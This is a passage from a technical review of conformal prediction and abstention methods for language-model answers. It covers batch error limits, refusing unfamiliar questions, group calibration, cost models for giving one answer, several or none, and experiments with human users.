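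A designer who wants a particular accuracy also has to try several answer rates until the bound is high enough. This is another search over thresholds, so it needs the same correction.

The paper also introduces a new uncertainty score, which does not depend on the guarantee. The score measures how the blocks that store most of the model's factual knowledge change the internal representation of each word. Three signals measure how much these blocks add to the representation, how far they rotate it, and whether the result points in a direction typical of right answers. A trained classifier combines these signals with the model's own probabilities.

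Xu and colleagues compared this score with eight others on six datasets of factual, science, common-sense and mathematics questions. Of the answers given with the new score, an average of 75.0% were right, the highest of the nine. They show the other methods' accuracies only in graphs, but they also report AUROC, here the chance that a score ranks a right answer as less uncertain than a wrong one. For Gemma-3-4B, the averages over the six datasets were:

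| Score | Main signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New geometric score | Changes in internal representations | 0.792 |
| SAR | Word probabilities weighted by relevance | 0.667 |
| Perplexity | Word probabilities | 0.655 |
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning between samples | 0.632 |
| Eigen Score | Internal representations | 0.610 |
| Focus | Attention patterns | 0.600 |
| P(True) | The model's own rating of its answer | 0.575 |
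| Attention Score | Attention patterns | 0.522 |
| ATRMD | Distances between internal representations | 0.515 |

The new score had the advantage of learning from labelled answers. Xu and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on seven of the other scores, but this often made them worse. A classifier can learn little from a single number, so a comparison with other detectors trained on many internal signals would be more informative.

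### A limit for a whole batch

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, consider a batch of new questions that the wrapper processes together. They limit the expected share of wrong answers among those the wrapper selects from the batch, and count an empty selection as zero. Statisticians call this the false discovery rate. The method works as follows:

1. Train a predictor on separate questions to estimate how likely an answer is to be right.
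2. For each new answer, count the wrong calibration answers that look at least as good to the predictor. Add 1 and divide by n+1 to get a conformal p-value.
3. Sort the p-values of the m new answers from smallest to largest.
4. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and select the first k answers. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

With 99 calibration questions, ten new questions and α = 0.1, the k-th smallest p-value has to be at most 0.01 × k. If the six smallest are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09, and the other four are above 0.1, the wrapper selects the first five answers. The sixth fails because 0.09 is more than 0.06. Whether the wrapper answers a question therefore depends on the other questions in the batch.

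The sixth answer would pass in a batch of its own, because its p-value would only have to be at most 0.1. But the guarantee would be weaker. With one question, the share of wrong answers is 1 if the wrapper gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a correct one or abstains, so the expected share is the joint error. For a single new question, Conformal Alignment therefore gives the same guarantee as conformal risk control, and does not limit the chance that an answer is wrong once the user has received it.

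The same problem occurs in a milder form with batches. If the wrapper selects nothing from half of the batches and 20% of its selections from the other half are wrong, the false discovery rate is 10%, while the selective error is 20%. The difference matters little when batches are large and the wrapper nearly always selects many answers from each, because the two rates are then close.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on batches of 500 TriviaQA questions with two older open models. With the false discovery rate limited to 5%, the method selected about half of the right answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none of those from OPT-13B, which was wrong about half the time. The rate stayed within the limit on average over 500 runs. A simpler rule, which accepted an answer if the model's estimated probability of being right was at least 95%, did not meet the limit.

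A small calibration set prevents the wrapper from selecting only a few answers. The researchers used 70% of their labelled questions to train the predictor, so 100 labelled questions left only 30 for calibration, and the smallest possible p-value was 1/31. At a 5% limit, the wrapper must then select either none of the 500 answers or at least 323. With 2,000 labelled questions, that minimum falls to 17.

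Wang and colleagues report that their method, COIN, keeps far more right answers than Conformal Alignment, with 85% against 49% on CommonsenseQA using Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% error limit. But they scored a trial as zero whenever the error rate on the test questions exceeded the limit. Conformal Alignment keeps the average error rate close to the limit, so about half of its trials should exceed it even when the method works as intended. Even if it kept nearly every right answer, it would therefore score only about 50%.

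The same scoring rule probably explains why, with Vicuna-13B and a 25% limit, the Hoeffding version of COIN kept 92% of right answers while the Clopper–Pearson version kept 79%. This result is odd because the Hoeffding bound is never lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound for the same data and confidence level, so the Hoeffding version cannot accept more answers. But its error rate stays further below the limit, so fewer of its trials count as zero.

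## Refusing questions unlike the calibration questions

Every guarantee so far assumes that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. If the new questions come from a different subject, the true error rate may be far above α. A wrapper can guard against this by testing whether each new question resembles the calibration questions and refusing those that don't.

### How far coverage falls when the subject changes

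Kumar and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023, using LLaMA-13B, that coverage can fall when test questions differ from the calibration questions. When they calibrated and tested on the same exam subject, coverage was close to the 90% target. When they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, it was about 83%. Coverage was closer to the target when the two subjects were related, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

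Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on 16 open models. They used 17 exam subjects, which gave 272 pairs of one subject for calibration and another for testing. With LAC and α = 0.1, every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several models missed the target on more than half of the pairs.

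Their remedy reweights the calibration questions and does not refuse any questions. A classifier learns to tell the two subjects apart, and calibration questions that look typical of the new subject count for more when the wrapper sets its threshold. This raised the median coverage of all 16 models and made the sets modestly larger. The method needs a batch of questions from the new subject, but not their answers. Its guarantee falls short of 90% by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between subjects, which the designer cannot measure without those answers.

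### A p-value for each new question

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, test each question separately. Their method, selective conformal uncertainty, refuses questions on which the model is unusually uncertain:

1. For each calibration question, compute u_i, the entropy (scatter) of the model's answers.
2. Compute the entropy u of the answers to the new question.
3. Compute the conformal p-value, p = (1 + number of calibration questions with u_i ≥ u)/(n + 1).
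4. Refuse the question if p is at most a chosen level δ. Otherwise build the prediction set as usual.

With 99 calibration questions and δ = 0.1, the wrapper refuses a question if only four calibration questions are at least as uncertain, because p is then 0.05. If 30 are, p is 0.31 and the wrapper accepts the question.

The test also refuses some ordinary questions by design. It refuses 10% of them in this example if no two entropies are equal, by the usual ranking argument. Wang and colleagues set δ equal to α, so, oddly, a user who tolerates more misses also gets more refusals. At α = 0.3, the wrapper refuses about 30% of ordinary questions.

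A second version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if its own prediction set, calibrated on the other n − 1 questions, contains the right answer:

p′ = (1 + number of calibration questions with u_i ≥ u and a right answer in the set)/(n + 1).

The idea is that if the wrapper fails on a calibration question, that question is no evidence that the wrapper can handle another with the same uncertainty. Since p′ is never larger than p, SConU-Pro refuses at least as many questions as SConU.

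The paper states that p′ also falls to δ or below for at most a fraction δ of ordinary questions, but its proof wrongly treats the reduced count as a rank. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, nine have sets that miss the right answer. If those nine are also the most uncertain, a new question has p′ of at most 0.1 whenever it is among the 19 most uncertain of the 100 questions, counting itself. With δ = 0.1, SConU-Pro would then refuse 19% of ordinary questions, above the stated maximum of 10%.

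### Results within and across subjects

Wang and colleagues tested SConU mainly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Within a subject, the test made little difference. For Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on health and economics questions, it changed the average miss rate at α = 0.1 by less than one percentage point. The highest rate without the test was 10.2%, for Qwen on health. Wang and colleagues see rates above 10% as a sign of outliers that violate exchangeability. But random splits of one subject are exchangeable by construction, and an average over 100 splits with this much variation is typically off by about 0.3 points, so the 0.2-point excess could be chance.

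The effect was much larger when the calibration and test questions came from different subjects. With Llama-3.1-8B and α = 0.28, the wrapper calibrated on psychology questions missed on 83% of mathematics questions. After SConU refused some of them, the wrapper missed on 15% of the rest.

The paper does not report how many questions SConU refused, but the hit rates before and after refusal give a minimum. Refusing questions does not change the threshold, so it cannot turn a miss into a hit. Out of 100 mathematics questions, 17 were hits before any were refused. If hits made up 85% of the accepted questions, SConU accepted at most 17/0.85, or 20, and so refused at least 80% of the mathematics questions. In another test, Qwen2.5-32B missed on 56% of chemistry questions after calibration on biology with α = 0.2. SConU brought the miss rate within the 20% limit, which required refusing at least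 45% of the questions.

Part of the improvement comes from not counting abstentions as misses. When the calibration questions came from psychology or biology, the prediction sets for several other subjects averaged less than one answer, so many were already empty. Refusing the questions with empty sets removes misses from the count, but the user gets no answer either way.

SConU still slightly exceeded the allowed miss rate for some pairs of subjects, and SConU-Pro corrected this. When calibrated on psychology or biology, SConU-Pro returned a set with one answer for every question it accepted, and for most subjects none of those answers was wrong. Since the user had allowed a 28% miss rate, a rate of zero suggests that SConU-Pro refused far more questions than it needed to.

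### What the test misses

Suppose a wrapper calibrated on psychology receives a question about tax law, and the model gives the same wrong option in 19 of 20 samples. The entropy is low, about 0.20. If 60 of the 99 calibration questions have an entropy at least that high, the p-value is 0.61 and the wrapper accepts the question. The result would be the same if the 19 answers were right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two questions can have the same uncertainty when nearly all the answers to one are wrong and nearly all the answers to the other are right. They suggest testing several measures of uncertainty and refusing if any is extreme, but measures based on agreement all fail when the model repeats a mistake.

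The test therefore detects difficulty more than unfamiliarity. It refuses a hard psychology question, even though the guarantee applies to it, and accepts a tax question that the model answers with unjustified confidence.

A gate can instead examine what the question is about. *SCOPE* (unrelated to the method for judging answers that has the same name) keeps customer-service models to their intended topics. It trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations and sets the threshold using valid requests only, which limits the share of valid requests it refuses. In five tests with Llama-2-7B, AUROC was the chance that an out-of-scope request looked less familiar than a valid one:

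| Signal | AUROC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Probability of the model's top output | 0.47 to 0.91 |
| Distance from valid requests in the model's activations | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| SCOPE's trained classifier | 0.96 to 1.00 |

The classifier was trained on examples of out-of-scope requests, an advantage a designer may not have. Its hardest test was to separate valid banking requests from out-of-scope banking requests. To catch 95% of the out-of-scope ones, it had to refuse 18% of the valid ones.

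Even a perfect gate of this kind would refuse some questions the model can answer, because a model calibrated on psychology may also be good at tax law. The system could instead keep answering and use a score that is less sensitive to the subject. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang and colleagues combine answer counts with a measure of how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty at each layer. They report a better trade-off between misses and set size when the subject changes, but do not claim that their score restores the guarantee.

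### Coverage among the accepted questions

Like withholding any other sets, refusing questions can lower coverage among the rest, even if the subject has not changed. Take the earlier wrapper with 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, which includes options with a probability of at least 0.20. When the model is so uncertain that all four options reach 0.20, the set contains all of them and is certain to be a hit. If the ten most uncertain of 100 typical questions are like this, refusing them gives:

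| | Right answer in the set | Right answer not in the set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Refused | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Coverage is 90% over all questions but 88.9% among the accepted ones. With δ and α both at 0.28, coverage among accepted questions could be as low as 61%, rather than the 72% the user expects.

Refusals can also raise coverage among the accepted questions above the target. If the threshold is low enough that uncertain questions get empty sets, refusing those questions removes misses. The sets for the accepted questions may then be larger than necessary.

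The designer can fix this by putting the calibration questions through the same filter. With δ = 0.1, the designer removes the ten most uncertain of the 99 calibration questions and sets the threshold from the other 89. The formula gives k = ⌈0.9 × 90⌉ = 81. In the example, 80 of the 89 scores are at or below the old threshold, so the new threshold is the next score up. Coverage among accepted questions is then 81/90, or 90%.

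*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) proves that this works. Its general method swaps the new question with each calibration question in turn, and keeps a calibration question only if the wrapper would have accepted it in the new question's place. For a cutoff based on ranking the calibration questions, like SConU's, this leads to the simple rule above. SConU itself sets the threshold from all the calibration questions, so it lacks this guarantee. SConU-Pro's filter also depends on the right answers to the calibration questions, so the wrapper would have to repeat the swaps for every candidate answer.

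The problem can be severe when people select the results that look most promising. Jin and Ren cite a drug-discovery study in which the prediction sets had an error level of 1%, yet more than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active" were wrong.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) jointly optimizes the cutoff for accepting a case and the threshold for its prediction set. The aim is to make the prediction sets as small as possible while meeting one target for the share of cases accepted and another for the error among accepted cases.

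Filtering the calibration questions corrects for selection, but not for a change of subject. Even among questions that pass the filter, the tax questions may have much higher scores than the psychology questions.

### The same question in a different context

Coverage can also fall when the questions do not change at all. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. They then showed the models the test questions along with a made-up conversation in which other models answered. With LAC, one threshold for all four models and α = 0.1, coverage was:

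| What the other models answered | Coverage |
|---|---|
| No other answers shown | 90% |
| All gave the same wrong answer | 74% |
| Their answers differed | 94% |
| All gave the right answer | 94% |

Coverage fell more on some questions than the average shows. Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities to make a single predictor, and its coverage fell from 90% to 76% when the other models all gave the same wrong answer. On the tenth of questions where the right answer had only just qualified for the set, coverage fell from 87% to 47%.

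Reweighting the calibration questions cannot fix this, because the questions are the same in both conditions, so every weight is 1. A gate based only on the question would detect nothing unusual. SConU's test would not help either if the model became confident in the wrong answer, because the entropy of the model's answers would fall.

Recalibrating on responses that the models gave after reading wrong answers restored coverage to 90.0%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that answers only when the set has one member would then have answered 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under the original conditions. The designer would also need to know in advance when the model will read misleading answers.

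The shared threshold also hid differences between the models. Under it, Llama-3.1-8B had 99% coverage after reading the wrong answers, so it appeared immune to them. When each model had its own threshold, coverage was 72% for Llama, 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B.

### Differences between groups

An average can hide differences between subjects or groups of users in the same way. Suppose a wrapper limits the selective error to 10%, and 200 of every 1,000 questions come from people writing in a second language. Their wording is unusual, so the model is less confident and makes more mistakes:

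| | Questions | Answered | Wrong answers | Abstention rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 800 | 760 | 64 | 5% | 8.4% |
| Second language | 200 | 40 | 16 | 80% | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80 | 20% | 10% |

The wrapper meets its limit overall, but it refuses most second-language questions and is wrong on 40% of those it answers.

Calibration by group, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, gives each group its own threshold, as TRAQ does for questions the model can and cannot answer. Coverage is then at least 1−α in every group. The filter for accepted questions is a special case in which the accepted questions form the group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups, such as medical questions and questions from second-language users.

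Small groups make the thresholds less reliable. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) has groups of 32 to 355 calibration cases. It describes 93.0% and 90.3% as the lowest coverage for the smallest and largest groups at α = 0.1, but its formula, 1−α + 1/(n+1), gives the upper limit on average coverage. If no scores tie, the average is 90.9% for the smallest group and 90.2% for the largest. The two groups differ more in how much coverage varies between calibration samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points for the smallest and 1.6 for the largest.

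*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* measures what group calibration costs in abstentions. It sorts science questions from ARC Challenge into three levels of difficulty, according to the model's own uncertainty, and limits the selective error to 10% with the Clopper–Pearson bound. When the mix of difficulty levels changed between calibration and testing, a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. With an unchanged mix, the results were:

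| Model | Answered, one threshold | Answered, by group | Trials above the limit, one threshold | Trials above the limit, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

With group calibration, only about 2% of the answers from Qwen and Llama were wrong, far below the 10% limit, so the method abstained more than necessary. One reason is that it sets five thresholds and divides the 5% chance of a bad calibration among them. Each threshold therefore needs 44 accepted answers without a mistake, instead of 29. The method allows groups with as few as 30 calibration questions, but with five thresholds it cannot certify a group with fewer than 44.

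Calibrating by group gives every group the same error limit, but their abstention rates can still differ. In the language example, there might be no threshold that keeps the error for second-language users below 10%. The wrapper would then refuse all 200 of their questions, including the 24 it had been answering correctly. A designer therefore needs to compare abstention rates between groups as well as error rates. A stricter threshold cannot reduce the gap in abstention, but it can be reduced with a better confidence score or a better model for the disadvantaged group.

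## Choosing between one answer, several answers and none

When the top answer is uncertain, a wrapper can abstain or show the user several candidates. The better choice depends on how much harm it does to show only wrong answers, how much work it takes to check each candidate, and how much time or money it takes to refer the question to someone else.

### A cost model

Suppose that a model's top answer is right 60% of the time, and that its top three answers include the right one 90% of the time. A miss costs 1, and each candidate after the first costs 0.05 because the user has to check it. The expected costs are:

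- One answer: 1 − 0.60 = 0.40
- Three answers: (1 − 0.90) + 2 × 0.05 = 0.20
- Abstention: r, the cost of referring the question to an expert or another source

Abstaining is best only if r is below 0.20. For example, if a miss costs a company $100 and each extra candidate costs $5 in employee time, the company should refer the question to an expert only if the expert charges less than $20. If the wrapper could show only one answer, an expert would be worth paying at any fee below $40.

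Adding a candidate lowers the expected loss if its probability of being right is above 0.05. When the model's probabilities are accurate, the set with the lowest expected loss is therefore the LAC set with a threshold of 0.95. The user's loss function determines this threshold, instead of a target such as 90% coverage.

This calculation assumes that the user recognises the right answer on seeing it. Let h be the chance that the user picks the right answer from a set that contains it. The expected loss from showing three answers is then 1 − 0.90h + 0.10. This is 0.38 for h = 0.8, and it exceeds the expected loss from a single answer when h is below about 0.78. For someone who knows nothing about a medieval battle and picks one of three dates at random, h is one third and the expected loss is 0.80. If the wrapper lists the dates in order of probability, this user can take the first, but gains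 nothing from reading the other two.

The 60% and 90% are also averages, but the comparison applies to each question separately. Suppose the top three answers include the right one for 98% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones, and 20% of questions are hard. The average is still 90%, but a set has an expected loss of 0.12 on an easy question and 0.52 on a hard one, so referring the hard ones is worthwhile at any r below 0.52.

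### Measures of usefulness

Four measures describe what users get from a wrapper: the average set size, the abstention rate, the share of all questions that get a finite set with a right answer (the non-abstention coverage that Shahrokhi and colleagues report), and the selective error, which for sets is the share without a right answer. If users can recognise right answers, the policies in the example compare as follows:

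| Policy | Set size | Abstention rate | Finite set with a right answer | Selective error | Cost if r = 0.30 | Cost if r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one answer | 1 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always three answers | 3 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Three answers, hard questions referred | 3 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 0.16 | 0.22 |

A designer can improve any one of these measures by making another worse. Abstaining on hard questions lowers the selective error and usually the average set size, but raises the abstention rate. Longer lists increase the share of questions that get a right answer, but leave more work for the user. Set size can also be misleading when an abstain label counts as a member of the set, as in MedAbstain.

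### Learning when to give one answer, a set or nothing

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, use reinforcement learning to choose among all three outputs. Their method, Conformalized Abstention Policy (CAP), computes LAC scores for the right answers to the calibration questions and takes two thresholds from them, one for an error level α and a higher one for a smaller error level β. It then compares the score of the model's top answer with both:

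1. Below the first threshold, it returns the top answer alone.
2. Between the thresholds, it returns a set.
3. Above the second threshold, it abstains.

The wrapper's choice is partly random. Near a threshold, it picks each of the two neighbouring outputs with roughly equal probability, but further away it nearly always follows the rule.

To learn α and β, CAP repeatedly draws a pair of values, measures the resulting cost, and makes low-cost values more likely in the next draw. The cost is

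(1 − accuracy) + λ₁ × average set size + λ₂ × abstention rate − λ₃ × coverage − λ₄ × diversity,

where the λs are weights that the designer chooses. A set of k options that contains the right one counts as 1/k of a correct answer. "Coverage" in this formula means one minus the abstention rate, so the third and fourth terms both penalise abstention, and neither measures whether the sets contain right answers. The diversity term rewards an even mix of single answers, sets and abstentions, even if the questions do not call for one.

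Tayebati and colleagues tested CAP on ten multiple-choice datasets. Five consisted of questions about images, and the other five were the text tasks that Ye and colleagues used. Every question again had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". Averages over five datasets for three of the models were:

| Model | Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Set size | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
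| Yi-34B (text) | LAC | 91.5% | 87.0% | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| | APS | 96.8% | 87.8% | 2.47 | 0.68 |
| | CAP | 93.9% | 88.8% | 1.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-14B (text) | LAC | 90.9% | 80.6% | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| | APS | 96.0% | 81.4% | 2.74 | 0.61 |
| | CAP | 92.7% | 81.0% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B (images) | LAC | 90.3% | 84.1% | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| | APS | 96.9% | 84.9% | 2.47 | 0.71 |
| | CAP | 93.4% | 86.6% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

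CAP separated right answers from wrong ones best (the AUROC column), but its accuracy was at most a few points higher than the other methods'. Coverage in these results counts abstentions that avoided a wrong guess as successes. The results tables omit abstention rates, so readers cannot tell how much of the coverage comes from right answers. CAP's set sizes exclude questions where it gave a single answer or abstained.

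### Whether CAP keeps the coverage guarantee

The proof in the paper covers an ordinary prediction set with one fixed threshold. Contrary to what Tayebati and colleagues argue, minor changes do not extend it to two thresholds, because CAP keeps only the top option when that option's score is below the first threshold. In the earlier Suez Canal example, the LAC threshold was 0.80 and the set was {1859, 1869}. The top option, 1859, had a score of 0.60, so CAP would usually return 1859 alone and lose the right answer, 1869.

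The loss can be large. The right answer never scores lower than the top answer, so whenever the right answer falls below the first threshold, the top answer does too. When α = 0.1, this happens on at least 90% of questions, and without the random choice CAP returns a single answer to all of them. If the model is right 60% of the time, 40 of every 100 top answers are wrong, and CAP can replace at most ten of them with a set or an abstention. It therefore misses on at least 30% of questions, even if every abstention counts as a hit.

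Learning can raise α so that more questions get sets, but the theorem then no longer guarantees 90% coverage, even for ordinary sets. Random choice isn't a problem in itself, but in CAP it can replace a set that contains the right answer with a single wrong answer. The printed algorithm also lets β exceed α, which puts the thresholds in the wrong order and gives sets a negative probability.

According to the paper's description, the algorithm adjusts α and β using the cost computed on the test questions, so tuning and evaluation did not use separate data. Overfitting is probably slight, since only two numbers are fitted to thousands of questions, but LAC and APS had no such tuning. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies may overfit or distort the guarantee, and recommend validating them on other data. A designer could learn the policy on one batch of questions and certify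 its error rate on another.

### Adding a set of responses to an abstention rule

Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, combine a rule for answering or abstaining with a set of sampled responses. Their method, ACSE, draws ten responses and calculates an uncertainty score, a version of semantic entropy that runs from 0 to 1. It raises this score if the grouping of responses by meaning looks unreliable, for example because the largest group is small or its members differ.

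In the paper's example, nine of ten responses name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra. The initial score is 0.55. With a cutoff of 0.58, the wrapper would answer "Sydney", but the adjustment raises the score to 0.62, so the wrapper abstains. If all ten responses named Sydney, the initial score would be zero. The adjustment multiplies the odds of the score, so the score would stay at zero and the wrapper would wrongly answer "Sydney".

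ACSE has two guarantees, each for a different part of the output:

- **Answering or abstaining:** the cutoff comes from calibration questions that the model answered correctly. When the model's answer to a new question is right, the wrapper gives it with probability at least 1−α.
- **The response set:** this threshold comes from the scores of right responses. A right response to a new question stays in the set with probability at least 1−α.

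Both guarantees limit how many right answers are lost, but not how many wrong ones are given. According to the abstract, however, the error rate among accepted responses stays below the user's limit. Suppose the model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the uncertainty score is random noise, and α = 0.1. The wrapper gives 54 of the right answers and 36 of the wrong ones, so 36 of its 90 accepted responses, or 40%, are wrong.

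The second guarantee also requires exchangeable responses. ACSE violates this by pooling all the correct responses to each calibration question, because responses to one question resemble each other more than they resemble a response to a new question. Keeping one randomly chosen correct response per question would fix this.

Karimi and colleagues report these results:

| α | Questions answered | Right answers kept | Selective error | Average set size |
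|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.4% | 97.1% | 4.4% | 1.32 |
| 0.10 | 75.8% | 92.3% | 8.8% | 1.07 |
| 0.20 | 89.4% | 83.5% | 17.8% | 1.08 |

The selective errors are all below α, but the figures cannot all come from the published rule. A higher α lowers the cutoff, so the wrapper should answer fewer questions, yet the share answered rises from 55% to 89%. The first three results in each row also imply that the model's accuracy without abstention is 55%, 75% and 88%, but α cannot affect that accuracy. The table is therefore not good evidence that ACSE limits the selective error in practice.

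### Asking again with fewer options

A wrapper can also use the prediction set to get a better single answer. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) remove the options outside the set and ask the model the question again with only the remaining options. If the set is empty, has one member or contains every option, the wrapper keeps the original answer, so it never abstains.

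In the cost example, the right answer is among the top three 90% of the time. If the model picks it in 75% of those cases when asked again to choose from the three, its accuracy rises from 60% to 67.5%. Accuracy improves only if the model picks the right answer from more than two thirds of the sets that contain it.

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested three open models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ToolAlpaca (choosing the right software tool), with 4, 10 or 15 options per question and α = 0.05. With the model's own probabilities as scores, accuracy rose in 18 of the 27 combinations and fell in eight. With scores from a small network trained to make the sets smaller, it rose in 23 and fell in three. Some results with the trained scores were:

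| Model and questions | Options | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ToolAlpaca | 15 | 81.4% | 88.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 15 | 53.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, TruthfulQA | 10 | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 15 | 37.2% | 37.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 4 | 70.3% | 69.3% |

The gains were largest when questions had many options, because there were more wrong ones to remove. The gains also depend on α, since a very small α removes few options and a large one removes too many right answers.

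When the wrapper scores options by the model's own probabilities, every non-empty set contains the model's first answer, so the wrapper can remove the right option only if the first answer was already wrong. Accuracy therefore falls only when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one on the second attempt. On four-option MMLU questions where two options remained, for instance, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 66.9%. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest that the occasional drops occur because the wrapper removes the right option, which makes the second answer certain to be wrong. That cannot explain the drops when the score is the model's own probabilities, but a separately trained score could also remove a right first answer.

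The 95% coverage guarantee applies to the shortened list, not to the final answer. A user who needs reliable answers may do better with abstention. On ten-option MMLU questions, Phi-3-mini was right 95.8% of the time when the list had only one option, which happened on 17.9% of questions. Asking the model again gave an answer to every question, but only 61.6% were right. The paper also tests a compromise that keeps the model's answer when the list is short and refers the question to a person when it is long.

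### Experiments with people

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised experiment with 450 paid participants. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of a named entity in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage.

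People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three labels on all three tasks. The differences were statistically significant and medium-sized (0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations). On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The conformal sets averaged 2.49 labels, and their size indicated how certain the model was. When another 50 people saw sets averaging 2.77 labels, their accuracy was 56.9%. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

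The model's top answer was right more often than people who were shown conformal sets on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time. With the penalties from the earlier example, accepting that answer would give an average penalty of 0.33 per question, compared with 0.48 for the sets. Although 91.8% of the sets contained the right label, people chose that label in at most about 64% of those cases. They were not shown which label the model ranked first.

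Requiring people to choose an answer from the set can also make them more accurate. In Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, 2,751 participants made 194,407 judgements about images, and those who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could ignore it. However, under this restriction, someone who would have been right alone will be wrong if the set omits the right label. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use conformal risk control to limit how often this happens, and find that a stricter limit can reduce average accuracy.

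None of these experiments let participants decline to answer. The closest to an abstain option is in Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, where the system could withhold its suggestions and leave an image to the person. In their first experiment, which did not include this feature, 30 participants labelled 18 images with the help of either the model's top label or a conformal set. Sets did not improve accuracy, which was 76% in both groups, but they did increase trust in the model, which people rated at 8.0 out of 10 with sets and 5.9 with the top label.

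Babbar and colleagues then added a rule that leaves an image to the person when the person is likely to do better than the model. They calibrated the sets only on the remaining images, so the coverage guarantee applies only to those. Participants were more accurate with this system than with ordinary conformal sets, and found its sets more useful. Cresswell and colleagues object that Babbar and colleagues picked the test images by hand, partly to include cases where the top label was wrong, and that this breaks exchangeability with the calibration images.

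These tasks also differ from factual questions, where a user may be unable to recognise the right answer in a list. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue more generally that it is unclear how useful prediction sets are to people, because a coverage guarantee has no simple connection to the decision-maker's goals. An experiment on abstention would need to let participants refer a question for a stated penalty, and compare their total penalties when they are shown one answer, a set of answers or no suggestion.
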